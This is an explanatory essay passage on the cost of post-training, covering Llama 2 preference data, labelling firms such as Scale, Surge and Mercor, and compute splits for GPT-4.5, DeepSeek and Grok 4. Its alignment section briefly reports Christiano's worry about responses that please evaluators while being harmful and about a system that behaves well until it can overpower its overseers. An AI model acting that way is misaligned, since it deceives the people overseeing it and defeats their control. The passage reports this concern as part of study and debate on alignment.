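Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and 1,418,091 preference comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model trained on an old version's responses can score a newer version's responses inaccurately.

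Many of the researchers at first preferred training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds partly because they checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as the annotators' own, so paying people to write more demonstrations seemed poor value. Touvron and colleagues also argued that a model trained on demonstrations learns its annotators' bad answers along with the good ones, and can't do better than the best writer among them. But people can judge writing they couldn't have produced themselves.

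The reward models were still improving as Meta collected more preference data, which gave it a reason to keep buying it. But the paper doesn't compare buying preference data with spending the same money on better demonstrations, so the case for it rests partly on the researchers' judgement.

*Llama 2 follow-up*, an issue of Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Meta paid about $8 million for the comparisons, or between $5 and $6 each. Lambert had first estimated $20 million but had miscounted the turns in each conversation. He estimated that the whole project cost $20–45 million.

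Pretraining all four sizes of Llama 2 took 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost $3.3–6.6 million at an assumed price of $1 to $2 per hour. The preference data may well have cost more than that. InstructGPT's labelling, by contrast, had almost certainly cost little compared with training GPT-3. Both Llama 2 costs are outside estimates, and the one for computing leaves out failed runs and the engineers' pay. Still, post-training seems to have gained a larger share of the money for at least one important model within eight months of ChatGPT.

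Meta seems to have kept spending on comparisons. Interconnects later estimated that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for a single final model. By then, demonstrations were going out of favour. Another issue of Interconnects observed that the market for written instructions was shrinking with Llama 3.1, because the best models were more reliable than people on all but the most specialised topics. Thomas Scialom, a lead researcher on the Llama 2 paper, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF.

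### The companies that sell human data

Much of this money went to data-labelling companies. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* explains that pretraining on raw text had reduced AI laboratories' need for large labelled datasets, and that the industry moved towards post-training services. The work also came to require more skill. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, notes that judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is good takes medical training.

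Scale AI supplied many of the early ratings and had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded and built without outside investors, overtook it in revenue that year. *Surge AI*, an encyclopedia entry, gives its 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion and its staff as only 110, since contractors do the labelling. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025) implies a lower revenue figure, a little over $1 billion. It adds that Scale had raised $1.5 billion from investors and was not profitable in 2024.

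In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a senior job at Meta. OpenAI then stopped using Scale for labelling because a competitor now owned nearly half of it. Meta paid more than a thousand times Lambert's estimate for Llama 2's preference data, but it was buying part of a company and hiring Wang, so the price shouldn't be counted as spending on post-training. Nor does the price show how much labelling Meta intended to use.

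Mercor is a better example of what laboratories were buying by 2026. It began in 2023 as a hiring tool and now pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to evaluate and improve models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that $614 million came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

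Mercor also sells evaluations, so not all of this revenue is for training. Depending on so few customers is also risky. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of a security breach.

Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July 2026, builds environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is simulated software in which an agent practises a task, such as correcting an invoice in a mock accounting system, and a program checks the result. An expert may design the task once, and a model can then attempt it thousands of times without a human rating each attempt. Some researchers think environments will replace part of the market for human feedback, which would explain why Mercor, which sells human feedback, bought a company that builds them. According to AllMind, a site that summarises business news, Anthropic was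 reportedly considering spending more than $1 billion on environments.

In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Foody expects ordinary businesses to post-train open models for their own work, at a fraction of what the leading laboratories spend. Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

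### Human data against computing

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the labelling industry's 2024 revenue was 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train leading models. If this meant that laboratories spent three times as much on people as on chips, post-training would already account for most of their budgets.

Zhu and Kang compare the total revenue of several labelling companies with the cost of one final training run for each of six models, leaving out all the experiments that come before a final run. They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but explain that this mostly reflects Mercor, which had started from almost nothing. Scale was already a large company in 2023, so the industry as a whole can't have grown nearly that fast.

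One of their case studies has a similar weakness. They estimate that the data for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as its $500,000 of training compute. They multiplied about 140,000 training problems by $100 each, which is a guess at what human labelling would cost, not a price that MiniMax paid.

The comparison reverses when experiments are included. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final training of released models. Final training's share was also low at two Chinese companies, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Scale and Surge together had about $2.1 billion in revenue from all their customers in 2024, using the higher estimate for Surge,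 which is less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development compute.

Both pretraining and post-training involve experiments, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI divides them between the two. Post-training can require a surprising number of experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, describes running each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, because there is less theory to guide the choice than in pretraining. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 GPU-hours, and counting only the successful run would leave out three-quarters of them. Even so, pretraining took most of the project's GPU-hours.

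Total computing capacity grew so fast in these years that post-training could expand greatly without taking capacity from other work. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. In 2025, about half of that capacity served users and the rest went to research and training. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

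### GPT-4.5 and the compute split

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an even smaller share for post-training, 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. That figure excludes the reinforcement learning used to train an earlier R1-series model, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. Even so, these numbers give little sign that the industry had turned away from pretraining after ChatGPT.

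OpenAI itself bet heavily on pretraining with GPT-4.5, which it released on 27 February 2025 after a training run that probably began in May 2024. To estimate the cost, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a total of $130 million and the high figures $1.2 billion. The midpoints give about $480 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs in that period.

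Most reviewers considered GPT-4.5 a modest improvement on GPT-4o, although developers paid 30 times as much per input token. OpenAI withdrew it from the API in July 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but not with the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason at length. Very large pretraining runs disappointed elsewhere too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

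GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A simplified version of Epoch AI's figures shows why OpenAI might have chosen this. If a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling the post-training raises the total to $206 million, while tripling the pretraining raises it to $602 million. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, so a developer would try scaling post-training first.

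The same arithmetic limits how long the shift can last. Once pre-training and post-training each cost $200 million, tripling spending on post-training doubles the total from $400 million to $800 million.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of its progress came from post-training. It also says that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining, while Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got large gains from it over the same period. OpenAI therefore relied on post-training partly because of these difficulties, and not just because the whole industry had learned its value.

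The table compares the two stages for models with some public information. The figures use different measures, and some count only reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Date | Post-training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B | 2022 | 1.8% of compute | OpenAI's figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek's figures |
| DeepSeek-R1, RL only | January 2025 | 5% of GPU-hours, or 20% of cost | Lambert's figure, and an earlier estimate from Epoch AI |
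| Grok 4, RL only | July 2025 | about 100%, or about 20% | xAI's statement, and an outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% of cost | DeepSeek's figure |

Epoch AI made the 20% estimate for R1 in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, which also warns that you can't tell from good test scores how much reinforcement learning a model had. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, but its reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as its pretraining. It probably needed so little because it had first been trained on R1's worked solutions.

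Both figures for Grok 4 may be right. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that xAI spent equally on the two stages, and Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this was ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3. But much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating long responses, which leaves chips partly idle, so equal time on the same chips could easily mean only a fifth as many calculations.

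*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits a larger post-training budget with bringing the model level with GPT-5. Post-training's share was clearly higher than the 0.2% for V3 a year earlier. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from the marketing agency Digital Applied, claims that the leading laboratories now use more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Its main evidence is Composer 1.5, a coding model for which Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor makes a coding tool, so its ratio is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google does. By late 2026 post-training almost certainly had a larger share of compute than in 2022, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it had overtaken pretraining across the industry.

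Post-training's share may not keep rising. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that a model gains as much from 100 times more computing when it is used as from about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning only while they were doing very little of it.

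### Post-training and alignment research

Because OpenAI's alignment researchers built InstructGPT, it was easy to count any spending on post-training as spending on alignment. Christiano argued in January 2023 that progress on RLHF should not automatically count as progress on alignment. A response can please evaluators and still be harmful. Christiano was especially concerned about a future system that behaves well until it can overpower the people overseeing it. He had worked on RLHF partly to prepare for harder problems, such as getting correct answers from a model when no human can check them. A company can hire hundreds of people to make a chatbot more helpful without making progress on that problem.

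In July 2023 OpenAI also formed a Superalignment team to work on such problems, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

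Even a kept promise would have shrunk in relative terms, because it applied to what OpenAI had already secured. If that meant roughly the 103,000 chips of Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, a fifth would be about 21,000, or just over 1% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. (The promise would have been larger if "secured" included chips on order.)

Schulman's departure also suggests that people inside OpenAI saw post-training and alignment as different kinds of work. He had led post-training, and when he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment.

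### The argument over $10 billion

If post-training made AI more commercially attractive, research on RLHF may have sped up a race between companies. Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, basing this partly on the race it had started between Google and Microsoft. He credited at least half of the effect to RLHF, which implies $5 billion or more.

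Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He thought Habryka was attributing far too much to ChatGPT, when investors were also responding to GPT-3, image generators and coding models. He also thought the money would soon have come anyway, because the public would have noticed how good language models were by the time GPT-4 was released. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

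Much of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion. On that narrower count, $10 billion would be an increase of 20%.

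They still disagreed about how much the money mattered. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building such systems than most AI investment does. He also worried that bringing more companies into the race would make regulation harder. Another participant suggested the opposite, that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.
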